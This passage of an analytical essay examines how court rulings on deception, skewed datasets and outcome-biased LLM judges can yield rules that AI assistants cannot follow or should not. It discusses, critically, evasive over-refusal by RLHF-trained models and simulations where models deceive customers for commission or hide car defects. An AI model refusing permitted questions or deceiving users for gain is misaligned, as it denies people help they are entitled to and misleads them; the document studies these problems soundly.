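Computer scientists met a general form of this problem in the late 1980s, while trying to automatically generate *reactive systems*, programs that keep responding to inputs they do not control, from specifications. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Fair Realizability and Synthesis*, credits the approach to Pnueli and Rosner, to Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, and to Dill and Wong-Toi. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper begin *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* by observing that a specification is useless if no concrete implementation can realize it.

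*Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) defines a *strategy* as a function that takes the inputs received so far and returns the next output, so a strategy cannot use future inputs. A specification is *realizable* if at least one strategy meets it whatever inputs arrive. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes this as a game between the system and its environment. If the environment can force a violation against every strategy, the specification is unrealizable, even if some sequences of inputs and outputs would satisfy it.

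*Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) gives the example of an arbiter, a program that shares a resource among several clients. One requirement is that the arbiter must never revoke access it has granted. But the arbiter can't tell whether a client that is still requesting the resource has stopped responding or will withdraw the request later, so it can't meet two of its requirements together. It can meet both if the designers restrict what the clients can do, so that after enough steps the arbiter can safely assume that a client will never withdraw its request.

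The same idea applies to a rule for a single decision. Write *i* for the information available when the assistant answers, *a* for its action and *w* for the facts that come to light later. A rule *R*(*i*, *a*, *w*) states whether the action complies. The rule is realizable if

for every *i*, there is an available *a* such that *R*(*i*, *a*, *w*) holds for every *w* consistent with *i*.

A judge who already knows *w* can easily check a weaker condition instead:

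for every *i* and every *w* consistent with *i*, there is an available *a* such that *R*(*i*, *a*, *w*) holds.

The realizable version of the condition requires one action that works for all the possible later facts, while the weaker version lets the action change with the facts. The rule "call the coin toss correctly" meets only the weaker condition. There is a correct call whichever way the coin lands, but no single call is correct for both heads and tails, so nobody can be sure of following the rule.

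Each ruling against a speaker is based on one *w*, the one that happened. In each case, the court may be right that a better answer was available for the customer involved. But even a hundred such rulings would not show that any single way of answering would have suited all the customers.

### Allowing some failures

Very few useful rules about conversation can hold in every possible future, so a developer may want to tolerate a small failure rate *δ*. The rule is then realizable if

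for every *i*, there is an available *a* such that the probability of *R*(*i*, *a*, *w*), given *i*, is at least 1 − *δ*.

If *δ* is 50%, anyone can follow the coin rule. If *δ* is 0.3%, the bank's short answer complies with a rule against causing losses, because it causes a loss in only 0.2% of cases. Kolt and colleagues list both "probabilistic specifications" and "formal guarantees" as possible levels of assurance for legal compliance, and a rule about later losses will usually need a probabilistic specification.

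The condition above includes the words "for every *i*" to protect customers whose questions reveal a higher risk. Suppose 1% of customers mentioned something that raised their risk to 10%. The average across all customers could still be 0.2%, so a developer who tested only the average would approve the short answer for everyone. The condition would require a different answer for that 1%.

The tolerance also has to apply to a single answer rather than to the bank's whole record. If the bank gives 100,000 answers and wants a 99% chance that none of them causes a loss, the risk per answer can be at most about 1 in 10 million. A court or journalist who asks why the bank let any customer lose $500 in effect applies that standard.

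A rule that an AI can follow without knowing the future can still be a bad rule. Nay imagines an AI financial adviser that takes enormous risks because it was first told to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement. Its designers change the goal to maximising the probability of a comfortable minimum. The adviser doesn't need to know the future to pursue this goal, but it does so by accumulating assets that the client can't sell without destroying their value.

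### Three rules for the bank

Suppose a developer reads the ruling against the bank and considers three rules for its assistant.

| Rule | What decides whether the assistant complied | Short answer | Fuller answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never leave a customer with an unexpected fee" | What the customer later has to pay | Fails for at least 2 in 1,000 customers | Fails if the customer misses the exception or meets another fee | Complies only on a narrow reading |
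| "Disclose when the risk exceeds 0.4%" | The risk estimated from the decision-time record | Complies at 0.2% | Complies | Complies at 0.2% |
| "Never assert what you believe false" | The assistant's beliefs and words | Complies | Complies | Complies |

A reader might take from the ruling a rule like "Never leave a customer with an unexpected fee." This rule covers every fee. Whatever the assistant says, a customer may skim past the exception, pay a charge from another bank, or ask just before the bank changes its prices, so the rule is unrealizable. It would be realizable if this exception were the only possible source of surprise and every customer read and understood the fuller answer, though the fuller answer's drawbacks would still outweigh its benefits.

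Refusing to answer does not solve the problem, because a customer who gets no answer may still be charged an unexpected fee. The developer could narrow the rule to "no answer of yours may lead to an unexpected fee". An assistant that always refused would then comply, because it would give no answer that could lead to a fee, but it would be useless. If the developer adds that the assistant must answer questions about fees, the assistant has the same problem as the arbiter, because it can obey either instruction but can't guarantee both.

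"Disclose when the risk exceeds 0.4%" is realizable as long as *risk* means the probability that the available evidence supports. At 0.2% the assistant may give either answer, and at 0.6% it has to give the fuller one. A careless reader could instead take *risk* to mean the rate that the bank discovers later. The assistant could then guarantee compliance by disclosing every time, since the rule does not forbid needless warnings. If the rule did forbid them, and the evidence were consistent with both 0.2% and 0.6%, no answer would be sure to comply.

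Later facts do not affect whether a speaker has followed the rule "Never assert what you believe false." The assistant believes the general fee rule, so its short answer complies even for the two customers who lose money. But the rule permits too much. A speaker can follow it while omitting an exception in order to mislead, or while repeating a false belief formed through carelessness. If Air Canada's chatbot can be said to have believed its wrong answer about refunds, it did not break this rule either.

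The assistant can always follow the belief rule, but a judge can still wrongly decide that it didn't, because an AI system's beliefs are hard to establish. Kolt and colleagues note that human concepts such as intent do not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. Someone who knows that the customer lost money may also infer too readily that the assistant foresaw the loss.

### A rule the assistant can follow but should not

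Hindsight can also produce a rule that is perfectly realizable but too strict. Suppose the court uses the right test, comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, but knows about the customer's $500 loss and puts the earlier risk at 1%. The expected loss is then

0.01 × $500 = $5,

which is more than the $2 cost of the fuller answer, so the court condemns an omission that was reasonable at the true risk of 0.2%.

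A developer who accepts the ruling writes the rule "Always state this exception." The assistant can follow it with every customer without knowing anything about the future. The rule costs customers twice as much as it saves them, but the assistant would still pass a test of whether it follows the rule.

The 1% is an assumption, and no experiment has measured how much hindsight raises estimates of a 0.2% risk in a deception case. It is five times the true figure, a larger multiplier than any Fischhoff found, but the rise is only 0.8 percentage points, much less than his average. Any estimate above the 0.4% threshold leads to the same verdict and the same rule.

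The error can do more damage if the developer knows the true risk. Someone who copies the court's 1% has a wrong fact about one exception, and the bank's own statistics can correct it. But a developer who knows that the risk was 0.2% and still trusts the verdict may conclude that a speaker has to spend $2 to prevent $1 of expected loss, and may apply that rate to other subjects. Better statistics would not correct this error, because the developer already had the right ones. Suppose a different exception affects 3 customers in 1,000 and costs each of them $300. The expected loss is $0.90, so a warning is worth at most $0.90, but someone who had learned the two-to-one rate would accept one that cost $1.80.

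An AI system may also apply an overly strict rule more thoroughly than a person would. A bank clerk might leave out the exception when a customer is in a hurry. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers write most laws expecting only partial enforcement, and that perfect compliance by AI systems could be undesirable. Their example is a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency.

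### Warnings, hedging and refusals

Rules of this kind also accumulate. If the bank has twenty such exceptions and each produces its own ruling, the assistant will eventually recite all twenty. On the same figures, each customer loses $40 in time and attention to avoid $20 of expected losses. A long list can also hide something important. Suppose one more exception applies to 5 customers in 100 and costs each of them $500. If the minor warnings cause one reader in ten to overlook it, the expected loss rises by a further

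0.1 × 0.05 × $500 = $2.50 per customer.

The assistant could keep the answer short by hedging, for example by saying that fees may vary and customers should check their terms. This is quick to read, but it doesn't tell the two unlucky customers what they need to know. It mostly helps the bank, which can cite it later.

Refusing is harder to justify. It prevents at most $1 of expected loss per customer, so it is better than giving the short answer only if that answer is worth less than $1 to the customer. If the answer is worth $10, refusing 100,000 customers costs them $1 million and saves them at most $100,000.

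Some evidence suggests that training can cause refusals like these, though it doesn't come from models trained on court cases. Caputo discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes the preferred kinds more common. Models trained this way to be harmless became evasive and refused questions that touched on controversial subjects, because the raters had rewarded evasiveness. Models trained with Constitutional AI, in which a second model compares responses against written principles, were much less evasive and explained their objections. This comparison comes from early work on Constitutional AI, published in 2022, so it doesn't show how often current systems refuse.

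The harm done when a chatbot refuses to answer is especially hard to see in a collection of rulings, because hardly anyone sues over an answer they didn't get. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, include refusal among the responses that crowd workers rate, so a worker can mark it as inappropriate.

### When companies can't predict the court

Companies have their own reasons to warn too much or too little when they can't predict how a court will judge them. Let *s* be the share of losses that lead to a claim, and *q* the probability that the court rules against the bank. The bank's expected damages for each short answer are

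0.002 × *s* × *q* × $500 = *s* × *q* dollars.

If ten of every 200 customers who lose money make a claim, *s* is 5% and the expected damages are at most 5 cents. That is far below the $2 cost of the fuller answer, but customers bear that cost. If the fuller answer costs the bank one cent per customer, the bank will use it whenever *q* is above 20%. Hindsight bias raises *q*. The bank then saves up to four cents per answer, while each customer is on average a dollar worse off.

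If the bank had to pay for precautions itself, the same low claim rate could make it careless. A staff check that prevented every loss would cost 50 cents per customer and save $1, but a bank facing only 5 cents in expected damages would not pay for it.

Uncertainty about the legal standard can cause excess caution even if every injured customer claims and the bank bears all the costs. Suppose a brief mention of the exception costs $0.50 and leaves an expected loss of $0.30, while a longer note costs $0.70 and leaves $0.15. The brief mention is better overall, at $0.80 against $0.85. But if a court might condemn the brief mention and would never condemn the longer note, the longer note frees the bank from the whole $0.30 of possible damages, although it prevents only $0.15 of harm. The bank will choose the longer note if its chance of losing in court over the brief mention is above two-thirds.

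### Liability as a price

A defender of case law could reply that a ruling against the bank need not mean the bank should have answered differently. Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The bank would go on giving the short answer and pay $500 to each of the two unlucky customers in every 1,000. This would cost it $1,000, while the fuller answer would cost its customers $2,000. The court wouldn't have to decide how foreseeable the loss was, so hindsight would distort its ruling much less. Compensation also meets the objection that two people bear the loss while everyone else gets a shorter answer.

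A ruling can require a company to pay for errors without requiring it to avoid every one. The Moffatt decision's remark that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website can be read this way. A developer who turned that remark into "never give incorrect information" would have replaced a duty to pay with a rule that the assistant can be sure of following only by staying silent. Kolt and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that legal alignment, their term for designing AI systems to follow legal rules and methods, is not mainly about deciding who pays for harm.

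Some legal proposals for AI explicitly address what happens after harm occurs. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offers courts a framework for dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users. It treats an AI system's predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This may help a court trace responsibility, but it would be risky to use as a design guide. If the bank's assistant recorded a 0.2% chance of loss before answering, a court might treat the record as proof that the loss was foreseen. A developer worried about that could decide not to record risks at all, which would remove the best evidence that the answer was reasonable.

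Damages can be treated as a price for the conduct in only part of deception law. Fraud requires scienter and negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness, so rulings on either condemn the defendant's conduct. Few people would accept that a bank may lie to customers as long as it pays $500 to each one it misleads. The price is also too low if only one victim in 20 claims, because the bank then pays an average of 5 cents per customer instead of $1.

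A developer who wants to treat liability as a price has to keep the amounts in the training signal. Suppose a model loses 500 points whenever a customer loses $500, and two points whenever a customer reads the fuller answer. The model then loses one point on average for the short answer and two for the fuller one, so training favours the short answer. Replacing the amounts with the label "deceptive" turns the price into a ban on the short answer. Even with the amounts, the averages are right only if the training data include the 998 customers who lost nothing.

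## How datasets built from deception cases are skewed

A developer can also train a model directly on the cases, without a written rule. In the bank's case, a training example would pair a description of the short answer with the label "deceptive". The label may reflect the court's mistake about how risky the omission was. The description may reveal the outcome, because its author knew that the customer had lost $500. And the dataset may leave out the 998 customers who read the same answer and lost nothing. Correcting one of these faults would not correct the others.

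Few existing datasets come from courts. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) surveys 289 reports on software that detects deception from words alone. Of these reports, 41.52% used fake reviews, and only 12.46% used statements that someone could check, such as a description of a video that the researchers also had. Another 25.95% inferred the labels from something else, which could be a judge's decision or merely a rater's impression.

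### Verdicts as truth labels

The second most reused dataset in this research consists of clips from public trials. Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, in *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data*, introduced it in 2015, and Loconte and colleagues found it in 24 of the 289 reports. It contains 121 video clips of 56 people, with an average length of 28 seconds. The researchers labelled 61 clips deceptive and 60 truthful, mostly according to how the trial ended:

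| Speaker | Label | What the label assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant found guilty | Deceptive, except on facts that the police had verified | The verdict is right, and the clip contains a lie |
| Defendant found not guilty | Truthful | A defendant whose guilt the prosecution could not prove told the truth |
| Witness whose testimony the police verified | Truthful | The police were right |
| Witness who supported a guilty suspect | Deceptive | The witness knew that the testimony was false |
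| Exoneree (someone convicted and later cleared) | Truthful | An innocent person's account is true throughout |

Under the fourth row, a false statement counts as a lie even if the speaker believes it. If a mother testifies that her son was at home on the night of a murder, and sincerely believes it, her clip would count as deceptive if he is guilty. The labels also apply a verdict about a crime to a few sentences of speech. In one clip labeled deceptive, a man denies any part in a woman's disappearance but also says he told someone that he was married, which could be true whether or not he was guilty.

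Exonerations show that verdict labels can be wrong. Labeling statements by verdict would have marked an innocent person's denials as deceptive until the conviction was overturned. New evidence can improve these labels by settling who committed the crime. But innocent people sometimes confess, so even a correct exoneration does not mean that everything the person said was true.

Hindsight bias probably has little effect on most of these labels, because a jury deciding who committed a crime does not have to estimate how foreseeable the crime was. It would have more effect on labels from rulings on fraud or negligent misrepresentation, because those rulings depend on what the speaker must have known or should have foreseen.

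The labels in DECOUR, an Italian dataset, are more closely connected to the court rulings. Its transcripts come from 35 criminal hearings of people convicted of false testimony or of falsely accusing someone, so the rulings were about lying itself. In *Semantics of Subterfuge*, Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026) count 945 false and 1,202 true utterances in the dataset, excluding those marked uncertain.

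Wrong labels also limit what a detector's score can mean. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a detector that is right about 90% of the statements will agree with only

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the labels. Loconte and colleagues estimate that accuracy is 5.2 percentage points lower with labels from plausible proxies, such as judges' decisions, than with verifiable ones. That is what random errors would produce, though the datasets differ in other ways too. Consistent errors are harder to notice. If courts regularly condemn reasonable omissions, a model can learn to condemn them as well, and its score will improve.

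### Scores that depend on a few clips

Researchers still use the trial dataset, but they now describe its labelling rules more simply. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tests large language models, describes guilty verdicts as indicating deception and acquittals or exonerations as indicating truth. That description leaves out the witnesses, whose clips can be truthful even when the trial ended in a guilty verdict.

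In July 2026, Samaradiwakara and colleagues compared 13 language models on the trial transcripts and six other datasets, scoring them by weighted F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of a model's uses of the label that are correct with the share of statements with that label that the model finds. Weighted F1 averages the two labels' scores in proportion to how common each label is. Scores on the transcripts ranged from 14.48% to 84.62%.

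This wide range of scores comes from a very small test. Samaradiwakara and colleagues kept a tenth of each dataset for testing, which is 12 or 13 of the 121 clips. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 13, with nine clips of one label and four of the other. A model that gave all 13 clips the rarer label would score exactly 14.48%, and three models got that score. A model that gave them all the more common label would score 56.64%, higher than the 48.11% of BERT, an older language model that had trained on the other clips. The best score, from GPT-4o, corresponds to 11 correct answers out of 13.

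Samaradiwakara and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the comparison with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. DeBERTa, a model related to BERT, had scored 29 points higher than BERT in the original comparison. Under cross-validation, DeBERTa's score fell from 77.53% to 61.46%, slightly below BERT's, which rose to 62.86%.

GPT-4o did better, averaging 78.14%, but for each test clip the researchers gave it four labelled examples, chosen from the training clips for their similarity to the test clip. Without examples, it averaged 53.64%. The examples may have helped it recognise how people lie, or they may have included another clip from the same trial. Only 56 people appear in the 121 clips, so many of them must appear more than once, and most of a guilty defendant's clips would have the same label.

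In *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) collected 41 deception datasets and identified the speakers where they could. Developers can then keep all of one person's statements in either the training set or the test set, which prevents leakage between the two.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four language models judge 700 statements without giving them any labelled examples. The statements came from the trial transcripts, hotel reviews, opinions about friends and two sets of interviews about cheating. The models were right in 54.6% of their judgments. They had passages from deception research to guide them in half of the judgments, but this made no significant difference to accuracy. GPT-4o's 78.14% is therefore weak evidence that a language model could recognise lies in a new trial.

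### Fraud that nobody caught

Datasets of accounting fraud have a different labelling problem. Researchers often take the examples of fraud from enforcement actions, such as those the Securities and Exchange Commission brings against companies that misstated their accounts. They treat the other companies as honest, although some have committed fraud without being caught.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 annual reports are fraudulent, and the agency has caught 100 of the frauds. The dataset then contains 100 reports labelled fraudulent and 9,900 labelled honest, of which 400 are fraudulent. An excellent detector flags 450 of the 500 frauds and no honest report. If it finds caught and uncaught frauds equally well, only 90 of its 450 flags match the labels, so 80% of its flags appear to be wrong. A second detector that flags only the 100 caught frauds gets a perfect score, although it misses the other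 400.

Training on these labels therefore rewards a model for predicting whom the agency will pursue. If the agency's choices are influenced by hindsight or by the biases that Choi and Pritchard suspect, the model may learn those too. The most recent reports are especially unreliable as examples of honesty, because an investigation can take years. The same report may be labeled honest today and fraudulent three years later.

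### Texts written after the result

The closest measurement of how much a case's text can reveal about its outcome comes from medicine. Benchmarks for AI diagnosis often use discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital and the diagnosis is known. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) checked such benchmarks with an audit called HINDAUDIT. They used hospital records to reconstruct what staff knew when each patient arrived, mostly sex, main complaint, vital signs and medical history. Four openly available language models then read different versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases and chose from 50 groups of diagnoses.

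| Text that the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct with diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of what was known at arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary written in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

A filter had already rejected benchmark-style summaries that stated the diagnosis. Deleting the remaining diagnosis terms from every version lowered all the scores by similar amounts, so the gaps stayed at about 14 and 20 points. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena" (black stools), which suggests bleeding in the gut. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,091 other patients, the gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points.

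They call these gaps an upper bound on the effect of hindsight because some of the extra information in the summaries was available when the patient arrived. A doctor in the emergency department would have asked about the illness, but the database contains no notes from those conversations, so the study cannot show how much was available. Changing the wording of the prompt also shrank one model's gaps, from 14.9 and 20.7 points to 10.0 and 7.1.

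Zhu and colleagues also examined a leak that benchmark builders usually worry about more. Some benchmarks let an AI agent order tests and use a second program to invent results for any test the patient never had. That program is often given the final diagnosis. Including the diagnosis made its laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing.

Six AI agents that could order tests and see the patients' real results also scored higher when they started from the later texts, by 7.2 points with the summaries and 12.5 with the discharge histories. Their ranking barely changed. A benchmark that leaks the answer may still identify the better of two models but overstate how well either would do with a new patient.

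These figures don't measure how much a court's statement of facts gives away about the outcome of a deception case. A judge has an added reason to select and arrange the facts, because the judgment has to justify the ruling. A court that rules against the bank might write that "the assistant told the customer only the general rule, although the bank knew that an exception could cost her $500." A court that rules for the bank might write that "the assistant correctly stated the rule that applies to 998 customers in 1,000." Both sentences are true and neither states the result, but most readers could guess it. Deleting words such as "deceptive" or "liable" would not prevent this. Nay's example gave away the verdict in a similar way, with the statement that the M&T Bank plan "failed to use its bargaining power".

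Research on predicting court rulings has this weakness when a model predicts the ruling from the facts as stated in the judgment. A high score might mean that the facts largely determine the result. It might also mean that the way the judge described the facts revealed the result. Predicting from documents the parties filed before the ruling would be a fairer test, although in a deception case the parties usually write those documents after the harm.

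The leak matters more when a dataset of judgments is reused for another purpose than when a model sorts finished judgments, where the judge's wording is a legitimate clue. According to Samaradiwakara and colleagues, *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper?* (2024) draws on synthetic dialogues and on criminal-law documents from CAIL2018, a dataset for predicting judgments. Its aim is to have models give objective evidence for a suspicion of deception. If a document presents the facts as the court finally saw them, some of that evidence may come from the court's hindsight.

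Removing later information is easier when the text has dates. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) collects forum posts from more than 700 games of Mafia, in which a secret minority of players tries to eliminate everyone else. Players often drop the pretence once they are out of the game, so the researchers deleted everything after the final vote, each player's last post, and anything that player wrote in the 24 hours before it. A court judgment can't be cut off in this way, because the court knew the result when it described even the earliest events.

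### Precision when deception is rare

Even with perfect labels and clean texts, a dataset can make a detector look much better than it will be in use. Three measures show why. *Sensitivity* is the share of deceptive statements that the detector flags. *Specificity* is the share of honest statements that it leaves alone. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. Write *p* for the prevalence of deception, meaning the share of all statements that are deceptive. Then

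precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a balanced test set of 1,000 statements, it flags 450 of the 500 deceptive statements and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 honest ones. Of its 500 flags, 450 are correct, so its precision is 90%.

Now suppose the detector checks 10,000 statements of which 1% are deceptive. It flags 90 of the 100 deceptive statements and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones, so its precision is

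90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%.

The detector's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but about 11 of every 12 flags are now wrong. Restoring 90% precision without losing sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.9%.

The 1% is an illustration, and the true figure depends on the setting and on what counts as deceptive. Most datasets contain a far higher share of deceptive examples. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combines 14 English datasets. In eight of them, about half the examples are deceptive. The share is 50.4% in the trial clips and lowest, at 5.1%, in messages from Diplomacy, a negotiation game in which players lie strategically. At 5.1%, the same detector would have a precision of about 33%. Markowitz and Levine acknowledge that lies were far more common in their test than in everyday communication.

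The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. When 1% of statements are deceptive, a program that calls every statement honest is 99% accurate, while the detector is 90% accurate. From published research, Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of the statements have the same label, models are right 83.6% of the time on average, which is worse than always guessing the more common label.

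A developer who knows the real prevalence of deception can correct for the skew. On the balanced set, the odds that a flagged statement is deceptive are 9 to 1. In use, honest statements outnumber deceptive ones by 99 to 1, so the odds are 9 to 99, or the same 8.3%. The calculation is easy, but the developer can't get the real prevalence from a collection of rulings.

### What case files leave out

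Correcting for prevalence also assumes that the honest and deceptive statements in the dataset resemble those the detector will meet. Case files leave out several kinds almost entirely:

- **Harmless lies.** An assistant claims to have checked the latest list of fees when it has not, but its answer happens to be right.
- **Near misses.** A seller hides a fault in a car's brakes, and the buyer's mechanic finds it before the sale.
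- **Honest statements that were followed by a loss.** A bank clerk says, on good evidence, that a transfer will arrive by Friday. A computer failure delays it, and the customer pays a penalty for late rent. Few such disputes reach a court.
- **Honest statements that nobody had reason to dispute.** These include the bank's answers to almost all of its customers.

Deceptive omissions are also scarce in other datasets. Outright fabrication was the main subject of 63.67% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, and the main type of deception in 73.2% of the datasets that Borgese and colleagues collected. Training a detector on fabricated hotel reviews does little to prepare it for an answer like the bank's, in which every word is true.

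A developer who notices that a set of rulings has too few honest statements may make the skew worse by adding some from another source, such as routine customer chats. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are deceptive, and that 10% of the deceptive statements and 2% of the honest ones lead to a loss. Most losses then follow honest statements, by 19 to 5. But if the developer takes the five deceptive statements from rulings and adds five honest ones from chats in which nobody lost anything, every deceptive statement in the dataset led to a loss and no honest one did. A model can get a perfect score on this dataset by checking for a loss, and will then misclassify the 19 honest statements that led to losses as deceptive.

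Similar accidents have happened in datasets of reviews. The most reused collection combines genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid online workers, so a model may learn to recognise the source instead of the lie. In a smaller set of book reviews, the genuine and fake examples were about different books. The word "thriller" appeared only in fake reviews and "Stephen" only in genuine ones. Samaradiwakara and colleagues found that several models scored 100% on this set.

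Testing a model on a different dataset can expose such shortcuts. Loconte and colleagues estimate that accuracy falls by 4.7 points on average in these tests, but researchers ran them on only 23.96% of the models. The tests also miss any shortcut that both datasets share. If a second collection of rulings also pairs every deceptive statement with a loss, a model that relies on that pairing will do just as well on it.

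### Labels from beliefs and incentives

AI honesty can be tested without verdicts, for example by comparing what a model says with what it appears to believe. A tester asks the bank's assistant several times, in neutral terms, whether the fee rule has exceptions, and treats a consistent answer as the assistant's belief. The tester then gives the assistant a reason to mislead, such as an instruction to sell as many accounts as possible, and asks again. If the assistant said before that there were exceptions and now denies it, the denial counts as a lie. The test doesn't require anyone to have lost money, and it doesn't count an honest mistake as a lie, because the assistant's statement then matches its belief.

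The test works only if the neutral answers are sincere and stable. An assistant that says "yes" six times out of ten has no clear belief to compare with its later statement. One that gives the same false answer in both conditions will pass whether it is mistaken or deceptive. The test also misses deliberate omissions, as does the rule "Never assert what you believe false".

The Diplomacy data use a human version of this method, in which players label their own messages as they send them. Each label records what the sender intended before anyone knows whether a lie will work. The method still depends on players reporting their intentions accurately.

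Other tests take their labels from the situation. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses five simulated settings in which a model can gain by deceiving someone but is never instructed to. In one, an investment adviser earns the highest commission on the product with the lowest expected return and the highest risk, and recommending that product counts as deceptive. In another, a car seller has a private list of defects, and concealing or playing down any of them counts as deceptive, so this setting does include omissions. The labels do not depend on whether the investment later fails or the car breaks down.

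The researchers could also return to the same situation many times, which no court can do. They stopped a model partway through its written reasoning, let it continue 50 times from that point, and measured the share of continuations that ended in deception. In some cases, a single sentence of reasoning raised that share by more than 30 percentage points.

But labels like these can also count errors as deception. In another setting, a guide who can see a whole maze gives directions to an explorer who can't, and earns money for each instruction. Any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so a model that misreads the maze gets the same label as one that prolongs the route for money. The Mafia dataset has a related weakness. It labels players by their secret role instead of labeling each statement, so a Mafia member's sincere complaint about the rules counts as deceptive.

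The simulations do not show how common deception is either. Merrill and Srivastava used only situations in which a model deceived some of the time, and kept one honest and one deceptive response from each. Their dataset is therefore half deceptive by design and leaves out every situation in which the model was always honest.

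## How language models judge conduct when they know the outcome

A developer with thousands of rulings is unlikely to read them all, but can use a language model to turn each ruling into a rule, label the conduct as honest or deceptive, and later grade another model's answers. Researchers call a model that labels or grades text this way an *LLM judge*. If knowing the outcome changes its judgments, it can add its own bias to the court's and repeat it across the dataset.

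A model can get the outcome from the text it is given, as when a summary of the suit against the bank mentions the customer's $500 loss, or from its training. Lawyers have written about *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, so a model's training data may include the result even if the developer shows the model only the chatbot's answer. Deleting the end of a judgment removes a stated outcome but not one learned in training. Researchers have studied both sources, mostly with accidents, everyday events, medicine and finance. None of the studies described here tested how outcomes affect a model's reading of deception rulings.

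### Early tests on legal responsibility

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave language models several psychology experiments that people had already taken. One, by Kneer and Skoczeń, tested hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility. The model first estimated the probability that someone's conduct would end badly. After learning whether it had, the model gave six ratings, covering the probability again, recklessness, negligence, blame, punishment and the person's reasons for expecting no harm.

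The outcome changed people's ratings by at most 0.83 standard deviations, but it changed the ratings of GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 by 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. A fourth model, Gemini Pro, gave 28 usable answers out of 100, and only its two probability ratings changed significantly.

These figures exaggerate the gap between models and people. An effect measured in standard deviations looks larger when the answers vary less, and a hundred answers from one model are more like one judge answering a hundred times than like a hundred judges. On average, the models' answers had about 54% of the spread of people's answers, which alone would turn an effect of 0.83 into about 1.5. The largest effects are much larger than that, so low variation probably does not explain them.

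In a second version, the model saw both endings before it rated either. This makes the comparison obvious, and in people it greatly reduces the outcome's effect on ratings of probability and negligence. For GPT-4, the differences in probability, recklessness and negligence were no longer significant. The effect on Claude 2.1's negligence ratings fell from 5.77 to 1.73, which is still very large. Most of the effects on Llama 2's ratings grew.

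Showing a model both endings can make its estimates consistent without making them accurate. GPT-4 put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 of its usable answers. A model that put the bank's risk at 50% whether or not the customer lost money would show no hindsight bias, but its estimate would be 250 times too high.

GPT-4 also continued to assign more blame and punishment after the bad ending, although it gave both endings the same probability. People in the roulette experiment similarly rated a gamble by its result despite knowing the odds. Higher blame is not necessarily a mistake, since many people think someone who causes harm deserves more punishment than someone who took the same risk and was lucky. But a developer who wants to know whether the bank's answer was reasonable should ask the model about risk and care, because asking about blame may lead it to count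 the loss.

Almeida and colleagues also repeated an experiment that bears on scienter. A company chairman who says he cares only about profit approves a programme after hearing that it will harm the environment or, in another version, help it. 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% said he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional in every answer and the help intentional in none. This suggests that an LLM judge may infer intent partly from how bad a result is, though it is not hindsight bias, because the chairman knew about the effect in advance in both versions.

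Another of their experiments did concern deception. In one story, a doctor wants a dying woman to believe that her son is well, although he has died in an accident. GPT-4's average judgments of whether such deceptions were forbidden, permissible or obligatory correlated at 0.96 with people's. However, the stories describe only what someone plans to do, so the experiment did not test whether a harmful outcome would have changed the judgments.

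### Newer models and instructions to ignore the outcome

The models in those experiments date from 2023. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, in decisions that managers might face. They found evidence of each bias in at least some of the models.

More recent results are less alarming. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one conversation, the model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, the model was told that the outcome had happened and estimated how likely it would have seemed from the situation alone. Some prompts also told the model to ignore the outcome.

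With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities on average than they had without knowing the outcome. This is the opposite of hindsight bias. The lower statistical bound on the average drop was 0.3 percentage points for Gemini at its low setting and 2.4 at its high setting, and the bounds for the other two models fell in between. Jhang does not identify the cause. The models may have seen these public test items in training, or the wording of the question may have affected their answers.

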